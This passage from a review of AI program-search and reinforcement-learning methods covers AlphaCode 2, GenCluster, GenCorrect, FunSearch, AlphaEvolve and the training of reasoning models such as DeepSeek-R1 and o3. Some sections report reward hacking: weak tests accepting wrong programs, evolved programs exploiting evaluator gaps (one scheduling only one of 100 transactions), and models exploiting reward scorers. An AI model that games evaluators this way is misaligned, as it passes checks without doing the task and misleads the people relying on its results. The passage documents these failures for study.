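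Another 42% of the programs in the new check were correct but too slow for the contest's time limit. Small changes to a short input rarely produce a long one, so the new tests did little to catch slow programs. This probably explains why the largest model appeared to solve 31.6% of the hardest validation problems but only 7.8% of some much easier ones. Li and colleagues attribute the high rate to slow programs and to the small size of the hardest group, which had only eight problems. The model solved none of the hardest problems in a separate test set.

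Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, found the same weakness when they ran 44 of AlphaCode's published solutions on the largest permitted inputs. Eight of the 22 C++ programs and five of the 22 Python programs took more than five seconds, while the most similar human programs usually finished in a fraction of a second.

Researchers have since also used CodeContests for reinforcement learning, where weak tests can lead to reward hacking. *CodeContests+* (2025), which built a revised version of the dataset, reports that tests made by random changes are often poor, both accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones. *CodeHacker* (2026) found that the CodeContests tests reject only about three-quarters of wrong human programs. This is compatible with the 4% figure, which was a share of the programs that passed and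 came from validation problems with more than twice as many generated tests as the training problems. *CodeContests-O* (2026) uses far fewer tests, about 40 per problem. A language model writes them, checks them against programs known to be right or wrong, and revises them up to three times.

Even the tests that contest websites use have gaps. *Codehacks* (2025) describes a study in which Liu and others ran additional random tests on programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted for 939 problems. For 43.1% of the problems, at least one accepted program was wrong.

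### AlphaCode 2

DeepMind's AlphaCode 2, announced in December 2023, kept AlphaCode's method but used versions of Gemini Pro, trained further with GOLD on about 30 million human-written programs. It again sampled up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and grouped the rest by behaviour. The main addition was a second Gemini model that estimated how likely each program was to be correct and chose the best one from each of the ten largest groups.

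Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) reports that AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent contests, while the original AlphaCode solved 25%. This put AlphaCode 2 ahead of about 85% of participants, compared with 46% for AlphaCode. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's result with a million.

Most of this efficiency must come from the better model rather than better selection. About 5% of AlphaCode 2's samples passed the example tests, so 100 samples would leave about five programs on average. All five could be submitted within the limit of ten, so clustering and scoring would make little difference. More samples still helped, with roughly the same diminishing returns as before. Google DeepMind considered the system too costly to run at scale.

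### GenCluster: when the largest cluster is wrong

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming competition for school students, has much harder problems than most Codeforces contests. It sets six problems worth 100 points each and divides each into subtasks, so a program can earn partial credit. Contestants may make up to 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI had already reached a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems with its o1-ioi and o3 models.

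In October 2025 a team at the chip company NVIDIA reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with gpt-oss-120b, an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, GenCluster. For each subtask, the model writes 5,000 candidate programs. It also writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input follows the rules of the problem. GenCluster keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it. It then groups the candidate programs by their outputs on 100 of these inputs, much as AlphaCode did.

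AlphaCode's method of ranking clusters by size no longer worked. It earned 299.87 points out of 600, no better than the 300.10 earned by picking programs at random. On problems this hard, correct programs are rare, and many samples may share the same mistake. If 30 of the 5,000 programs are right and 600 use the same faulty shortcut, the faulty programs form a much larger cluster.

GenCluster instead ranks the clusters by their wins in a tournament. From each cluster, it enters the program with the longest written reasoning in ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. In each match, the language model compares the two programs and picks one as correct. This raised the score to 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3. Choosing each cluster's program at random gave 406.49. Without clusters, choosing the programs with the longest reasoning did worse than choosing at random, so length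 seems to be a useful sign only among programs that behave alike.

Adding test inputs separates right from wrong programs more cleanly, but it also splits the programs into more clusters, which makes it harder to find the right one within 50 submissions. Samadi and colleagues found the best program among the 50 top-ranked clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took about the same number.

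### NVIDIA's models learn from their submissions

AlphaCode and GenCluster write all their programs before they submit any, and use the server's verdicts only to decide when to stop submitting. NVIDIA's next system, which Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, uses the verdicts to write better programs, as human contestants do.

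The method, GenCorrect, has five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and a selection program submits ten that differ as much as possible. In these standard rounds, the selection program compares the programs' text, not their behaviour. The next round's prompt includes several of the submitted programs, their scores on each subtask, and the best score so far on each subtask. It also includes instructions to choose an unsolved subtask and treat the earlier programs as optional inspiration.

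Ficek and colleagues trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models for programming contests. Nemotron-3-Nano-CC has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion for each token, while Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. They trained both models to imitate worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then trained Nano by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for any other. The table gives both models' scores on the IOI 2025 problems.

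| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, before contest training | 130 | 273 |
| One sample, after imitation | 280 | 304 |
| One sample, after reinforcement learning | 291 | not done |
| First GenCorrect round | 361 | 344 |
| Fifth GenCorrect round | 468 | 502 |

For Nano, imitation added 150 points and reinforcement learning only 11. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, as with AlphaProof, needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Repeated correction added far more, and the larger model, Ultra, gained most. Ultra was behind Nano after the first round and 34 points ahead after the fifth, so it apparently made better use of the feedback.

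GenCorrect also needs far fewer programs. It generates at most 6,000 over five rounds on six problems, while GenCluster generated 195,000 for its 39 subtasks. The models differ, so GenCorrect's advantage can't be attributed to the method alone. The detail of the feedback also seems to matter. In another competition, where the server reports only whether a program passed, Ultra rose from 9.0 to 9.6 solved problems out of 12 after two rounds and then stopped improving.

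In August 2026 the team ran a version of Ultra on the new IOI problems during the contest itself, with the same time limits, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 535.4 points. The best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. The system also used up to 760 GPUs, far more computing power than the contestants had.

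For this run, the team compressed the model's weights so that it wrote 3.7 times as fast. This lowered its single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points, which the team accepted in order to fit more samples into the contest. They used some of the extra speed in the last round, where Ultra wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. They ranked these programs by running them on generated inputs, an idea adapted from GenCluster. It is hard to tell whether the changes helped, because the standard version of GenCorrect scored between 495.0 and 545.8 in five later runs on the same problems, with an average of 521.7.

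## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models that propose, programs that score

NVIDIA's GenCorrect runs for five rounds, putting earlier programs and their scores into the next prompt. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, runs a similar loop until a language model has written about a million programs for one problem. FunSearch is meant for open problems, where a program can score any proposed answer but nobody knows the best possible score. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the loop to much larger programs. Researchers call this kind of loop *evolutionary search* because new programs are based on higher-scoring earlier ones.

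### One round of the loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues tested FunSearch on online bin packing, among other problems, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program has to put each into a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. The researchers write a skeleton that does the bookkeeping and an evaluator that runs a program on test sequences and counts the bins. The language model rewrites only one short function, which gives every bin a priority, and the item goes into the bin with the highest priority.

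Suppose that bins hold 10 units and that the store contains two programs. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Version | Rule | Average number of bins (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | first fit: the first bin with room | 41.0 |
| v1 | best fit: the fullest bin with room | 40.2 |

FunSearch builds a prompt from the two functions, with the worse one first, and adds the heading of an empty function called v2. The language model continues the text, so it tends to write what looks like the next improvement in the series. Say it writes this rule: use the fullest bin if the item fills it exactly, and otherwise the emptiest bin already open. If one bin has 4 units left and another has 7, and items of size 3, 4 and 4 arrive, the space left in each bin changes like this:

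```
                  best fit            new rule
start             4   7               4   7
item of size 3    1   7               4   4
item of size 4    1   3               0   4
item of size 4    1   3   6 (new)     0   0
```

Best fit leaves a gap of 1 and opens a third bin. If the new rule averages 39.5 bins over all the test sequences, FunSearch stores it with that score. It discards any program that crashes, runs too long or overfills a bin.

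FunSearch is more likely to include higher-scoring programs in the next prompt. It weights each program by e^(s/T), where s is the program's score (here, minus the average number of bins) and T controls how strongly the score affects the choice. With T at 0.5, the new rule is about four times as likely to be drawn as best fit, and with T at 0.1, it is about 1,100 times as likely. T falls as programs accumulate and then jumps back up, so the search alternates between trying varied programs and concentrating on the best. In practice, FunSearch applies these weights to groups of programs that have the same score on every test, then favours shorter programs within the chosen group.

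A single population can fill up with variants of one idea, so FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called *islands*, and draws both programs for a prompt from the same island. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands. If the best averages on four islands were 39.5, 40.1, 40.6 and 41.0, where lower is better, it would empty the last two. To restart each one, it would pick one of the first two islands at random and copy that island's best program.

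### What the store learns

FunSearch works with complete programs that construct solutions, whereas AlphaTensor assembles a solution part by part. The evaluator can score each program immediately, so FunSearch doesn't need a value function. The random walks through flip graphs don't need one either, but in FunSearch a language model suggests the steps.

The language model's weights never change, so after a million samples the model is no better at the problem than it was at the start. All the progress is in the stored programs, which affect the model only through the prompt. Keeping the weights fixed avoids further training, but progress on one problem carries over to the next only if someone copies the programs across.

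Searching over programs also favours regular solutions, because a short program can't describe a large irregular set. One of FunSearch's constructions contains 237,984 vectors, but a few lines of code generate them all. The search therefore concentrates on a small, regular part of the possibilities, which helps if the best solutions are regular too, as they often are in mathematics.

The method needs a score that rewards partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving for this reason. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so a nearly correct proof gets the same score as nonsense.

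### FunSearch on cap sets and bins

A *cap set* is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero modulo 3. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form one. We can't add (2,2) to the set, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions.

FunSearch's skeleton builds a cap set by repeatedly adding the permitted point with the highest priority, and the language model rewrites the priority function. In eight dimensions, this produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs found it.

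FunSearch also raised the lower bound on the rate at which the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it handled 12 coordinates in four groups of three. Rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made larger cases feasible and raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true rate is still very uncertain. Most of the gain came after the researchers had understood the first program, which they could hardly have done with a bare list of vectors.

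For bin packing, the table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum.

| Test set | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 (the fewest items in a standard benchmark) | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (the most items in that benchmark) | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000 items, sizes as in many scheduling problems | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000 items of the same kind | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch evolved the program used for the first two rows only on problems of OR1's size, but the program's lead over best fit grew on larger ones. Like the rule in the invented example, FunSearch's programs usually put an item in the fullest bin only when it fits tightly. Otherwise, they choose a bin where the remaining gap will be large enough to be useful.

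### AlphaEvolve: evolving a program that searches

FunSearch changed a function of 10 to 20 lines and did not benefit from larger language models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its prompts can include scores, program output and research papers, and the language model usually replies with edits to particular passages of the code. The original version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Scoring a program may take hours, so AlphaEvolve tries each one on easy tests first and drops the weak ones.

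In mathematics, AlphaEvolve usually evolves a program that searches for a solution rather than one that builds it directly. Each program gets the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it, and is scored on the best solution it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Early in a run, the programs that score well make large improvements to a poor solution, while later ones specialise in refining a good one.

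This approach produced AlphaEvolve's best-known result, an algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind started AlphaEvolve with a standard program that takes random coefficients and adjusts them step by step until the rank-one tensors add up to the multiplication table. Among other changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help such programs escape dead ends, and a penalty on coefficients far from a whole or half number. The evaluator rounds the coefficients to such numbers so that the final algorithm is exact. AlphaEvolve improved the records for 14 matrix sizes in all.

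Strassen's method applied twice takes 49 multiplications, but 48 had been possible in a weaker sense since 1968, through a trick by Shmuel Winograd. An entry of the product is the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄, where the a's come from a row of the first matrix and the b's from a column of the second. The first half of this sum is

```
a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₂b₁
```

The product a₁a₂ depends only on the row and b₂b₁ only on the column, so each needs to be computed only once per row or column. The 16 entries take two products each, and the four rows and four columns also take two each, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But the formula assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is false when the entries are matrices. Winograd's trick therefore can't be applied recursively to large matrices, whereas AlphaEvolve's algorithm can. Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote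 that such non-recursive algorithms exist.

AlphaEvolve's algorithm is also limited by its complex coefficients. It works for real matrices, but a complex multiplication takes three or four real ones, so the saving can disappear. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed this limitation with a 48-multiplication algorithm that needs no complex numbers. Applied recursively, their algorithm takes about N^2.79 multiplications for N×N matrices, compared with about N^2.81 for Strassen's.

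### Data centres and chips

AlphaEvolve's most widely used early result is a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 16 GB free, c and m are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 4 cores and 40 GB free, c is 0.5, m is 0.1, and the score is −5.8. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. On the second, the job would leave 36 GB of memory but only 2 cores free, so much of that memory might stay idle. Measurements after the rollout showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. DeepMind preferred the formula to a neural network trained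 by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers can read and debug it.

AlphaEvolve also found better ways to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It sped up the attention operation by 32% in one configuration. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips, although other design software independently found the same improvement later in the process.

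Some of these evaluators didn't have to check correctness. The scheduling formula ranks only machines that can already run the job, so a bad formula wastes capacity but can't produce an invalid assignment. Changes to the attention code could have introduced errors, so DeepMind tested each change on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) lists many more uses. One change reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. AlphaEvolve also helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are selected successes, and the update doesn't report how many attempts failed.

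### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, 2025) gives a better record of failures because it reports all 67 problems the team tried. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

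On some problems, the researchers asked for a single program that works for every problem size, and scored it on many sizes. This approach produced a general construction for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction in a space with finitely many points. Gemini Deep Think then proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, and people checked them by hand.

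The hints in the prompt made a large difference. In a related problem, the aim is to find small Nikodym sets, where every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve's sets at first left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually found such sets. For q = 101², that means leaving out about a million points instead of about 94,000, ignoring constant factors.

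Expensive language models were not always worth the cost. On a problem about autocorrelations, which measure how a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, a model with output tokens about 30 times cheaper needed roughly twice as many calls as a more expensive one. Many runs with the cheaper model beat the published bound for a few dollars, but on Nikodym sets it didn't find the most elaborate constructions.

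Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. It also needs someone to define a precise goal for scoring solutions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Many problems in Georgiev and colleagues' mathematical study already had an exact quantity to maximise, which may be why they took only hours to set up.

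### Evaluators with gaps

The search sometimes exploited the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a function that must be positive everywhere. A computer can't test every point, so an evaluator might test only a grid of points. The evolved programs can then find functions that dip below zero between grid points and score higher as a result. This can happen without training the language model, because selection alone preserves programs that score higher by exploiting the evaluator.

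*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a more blatant case in a standard benchmark. The task is to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as early as possible, and the score is 1,000,000 / (1 + finishing time). The evaluator checks that the schedule contains no repeats but not that it contains all 100 transactions. In two of 40 runs with AdaEvolve, an evolutionary method, the best program scheduled only one transaction. It scored 21,277, while the best programs from a method that scheduled all 100 scored about 4,400. Running the search more times made it more likely that some program would exploit the missing check.

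### Evolution against repeated sampling

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the language model the same initial program every time, which amounts to repeated sampling. With the same amount of computation, this version did clearly worse than the full system on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers (how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping). On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when they left out the background information, used only a small language model, or let AlphaEvolve change just one function.

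An outside test found much less benefit. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. The other method, which shows the language model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. On these problems, seeing earlier attempts seems to help somewhat, but choosing the highest-scoring ones adds little.

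ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected the comparison. The result also does not show that $20 of sampling can replace AlphaEvolve. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, both simple methods reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, one more than the previous record. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.

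How people posed the problem mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to include a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt can also distort comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains expert advice, and the system reached its best published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three when most of the advice was removed.

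The budget can even reverse the ranking of evolutionary methods. Oved and colleagues ran three of them 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On a task about moving data between cloud servers, one method ranked last on a single run but first on the best of 40. Sometimes 40 or 60 steps were enough, and the remaining steps would have been better used on new runs. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) found that dividing the budget between longer runs and new ones mattered less. On its hardest numerical task, one long run, several shorter ones and ten restarts performed about equally well.

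### Training the model during the search

Several later systems change the language model's weights while the search runs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) combines an evolutionary store of programs with reinforcement learning, using the evaluator's scores to compute the reward. With an open model of only 8 billion weights, it set new records for packing circles and for an autocorrelation inequality. Across two models and four problems, it did better with training than without. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not trained on, so they had learned some general skill at improving programs.

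TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), also trains on a single problem, aiming to find one exceptional solution rather than to improve its solutions on average. AlphaProof's test-time RL needs a large set of easier variants because a failed proof earns no reward. TTT-Discover can work on the original problem alone because its reward is a continuous score, so comparing even two poor solutions shows which direction is better. Because it relies on that score, it can't yet handle problems where an answer only passes or fails.

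Training a large model for every problem takes a lot of compute, so *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model to suggest a general change of approach, and uses a larger model with fixed weights to write the program. It is not settled whether training is worthwhile at all. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) keeps the model fixed and changes only the program, and reports that this worked better in its tests than changing the weights.

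### Coding agents and evolved game players

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model writes a change, and an ordinary program chooses what goes into the prompt and runs the evaluator. *AVO* (2026), from NVIDIA, gives all of this work to a coding agent. The agent can consult earlier versions and chip manuals, edit the code, test it and fix mistakes before it commits a new version. NVIDIA applied AVO to attention code for its graphics chips. The evaluator checks the code's output against a reference program and measures its speed. The agent worked for days on a single line of versions, without islands, so variety depended on the agent deciding to try something different.

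Evolutionary search has also been applied to the search algorithms that play games. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite parts of Monte Carlo tree search, including the formula that selects moves and the rule that backs up results. At the same time, AlphaEvolve evolved separate code for each game to supply the priors and value estimates.

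Evolving both at once makes it hard to tell which part deserves the credit, since a mediocre search can win with excellent value estimates. The researchers therefore ran each new search and a standard one, based on AlphaZero's formula, with the same game-specific code. They measured how much of the remaining room for improvement the new search gained:

```
gain = (new result − standard result) / (best possible result − standard result)
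```

If the standard search averages 0.2 in a game where a win is worth 1, and the new one averages 0.6, the gain is 0.4/0.8, or one half. Dividing by the largest possible gain puts easy and hard games on the same scale.

The tests compared the evolved algorithms with 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search in more than 400 game environments, with equal computing budgets. The evolved algorithms did well even on games not used to evolve them, and they remained competitive when trained neural networks supplied the priors and values, as in AlphaZero. One ranked first in all four groups of tests, though the researchers had picked it from several runs as the most consistent.

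## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning without a search tree

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the trial and error outside the language model, in a program that stores and scores attempts. A reasoning model does much of the trial and error in its own text, because developers have trained it by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and described its training, which uses no search tree.

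### Sample, check, compare

In RL with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a verifier scores each one, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

How strongly to reinforce an answer depends on how hard the problem is for the model. A right answer to a problem that the model usually fails is more informative than one to a problem it always solves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, therefore compares each answer with the others in its group. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

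```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of 8 work out like this:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
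|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all 8 answers are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Like AlphaProof, the method depends on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Two terms in the full formula keep the model from changing too fast. One limits the gain from raising an answer's probability in a single batch, and the other is a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

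PPO, an older algorithm that many developers use for language models, gets its baseline from a value function instead of a group. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that this usually requires training a second network about as large as the model. That network also has to predict from a partial answer whether the finished answer will be right, which is difficult when the only reward comes at the end.

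### One score for thousands of tokens

In AlphaZero, the search runs again at every move and produces a separate target for each position, even in a game the player loses. GRPO assigns one number to all the tokens of an answer. If a right answer has 10,000 tokens, training reinforces all of them with the same +1.73, including any wrong turn the model later corrected. If a wrong answer has 9,000 sound tokens followed by an arithmetic error, the sound tokens also get −0.58.

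These errors in credit average out only over many answers. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, generated 16 answers to each of 32 problems per training step. Over 10,400 steps, this came to about 5.3 million answers, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer at first and 65,536 later.

Within the AlphaGo family, the training of reasoning models most resembles that of the original AlphaGo's self-play network, which raised the probability of every move the winner made. It lacks AlphaGo Zero's central idea of training the network to imitate the results of a search. *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*, a set of notes on an interview with the AI researcher Eric Jang, describes the difference as one of labelling. AlphaGo's search supplies a better label for each move, while language-model training often treats a whole answer as a single action.

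### What DeepSeek-R1 achieved

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained only to predict text. It received no worked solutions to imitate. Training rewarded the model for correct results and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with numerical answers, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's.

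The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. They included more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The model thus learned to use more test-time compute because longer reasoning earned more reward.

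It is less clear how much of this behaviour came from reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train the base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and much mathematical reasoning. As a check, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, released before o1, in a similar way, and it clearly outperformed GPT-4o, a much more general model without this training. But in earlier experiments with two other small models, of 7 and 16 billion weights, answers became longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. Reinforcement learning evidently needs a base model that is already good enough to benefit from long reasoning.

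R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To train DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and more supervised training. A second round of reinforcement learning also used learned reward models to judge general helpfulness, but only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but its Codeforces rating was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero.

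### Why DeepSeek and Kimi did without trees

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had tried to copy AlphaZero's loop. They prompted the model to tag the steps of its reasoning so that each step could serve as a move in Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model. They then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process. The search improved answers at test time when the value model was trained beforehand, but the loop didn't achieve its purpose of continually improving the model.

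They give two reasons. First, there are far more possible token sequences than lines in chess, and when they capped the number of continuations at each point, the search could get stuck among mediocre ones. Second, the value model guides every step, so its quality limits the search, and they found it very hard to train one that could judge partial reasoning accurately.

The second reason is probably more important. AlphaProof's moves are also free text, but Lean checks each one. Ordinary written reasoning has no such check until the final answer, and a right answer can follow from a faulty argument.

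DeepSeek also tried *process reward models*, which score each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step, and harder to decide whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labelling was too slow to scale. The model in training could also learn to exploit the scorer, which then needed retraining. Process reward models were still good at ranking finished answers, but in DeepSeek's experiments the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. Guo and colleagues describe these as failed attempts, give no figures, and say others may still make the methods work.

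The Chinese company Moonshot AI made the same choice that month, using no Monte Carlo tree search, value function or process reward model in *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers regard long reasoning as an implicit search, in which a tree of attempts is flattened into a single text and the model can still refer to earlier attempts.

They also argue that a value function could do harm. Suppose that, from the same point, a model goes straight to the right answer in one attempt, and in another makes a mistake, notices it and recovers. An accurate value function would rate the mistaken step lower, so training would discourage it. A reward for the final answer alone reinforces both attempts, so the model also learns how to recover from a mistake. Reinforcing wrong turns, which looked like a defect of the single score, is therefore partly an advantage. A Go player can't take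 back a bad move, but a model can correct a bad step in its written reasoning by using some extra tokens.

### OpenAI's comparison: designed selection against more training

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, February 2025) compared two ways of improving on o1 in programming contests. For o1-ioi, engineers trained o1 further on programming and added a selection method much like AlphaCode's. For o3, they used much more reinforcement learning and no selection rules designed specifically for programming.

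At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. A separate program grouped them by their outputs on 256 generated test inputs and ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, the example tests, and penalties that OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The ratings below come from simulated Codeforces contests.

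| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, dropping programs that fail the example tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The designed selection raised o1-ioi's score by 407 points, 285 of which came from running the example tests alone. Moving to o3 added another 510 points.

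The olympiad scores show a similar order. A gold medal took about 360 of the 600 points.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, programs with the longest reasoning | 50 | 395.64 |

Only the score of 213 comes from the live contest. OpenAI ran o3 on the problems afterwards. The gap between 213 and 362 shows that o1-ioi had written many good programs that its selection method failed to pick. o3 beat both scores with 50 submissions chosen from only 1,024 programs per problem.

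o3 could run code while reasoning, and it used this to check its own solutions. When correctness was hard to judge, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its outputs with the solution's on small random inputs, such as strings of up to four letters. This is a stronger check than AlphaCode's clustering, because the simple program's outputs are probably right. o3 learned this strategy without OpenAI designing it, and OpenAI concluded that such learned techniques made o1-ioi's clustering and selection unnecessary.

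The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, however, because o3 also had far more training, and the version that took the olympiad test had newer training data. OpenAI reports no result for o3 with o1-ioi's selection method, which might have raised o3's score further. The later gains from GenCluster's tournament suggest that designed selection can still help a reasoning model.

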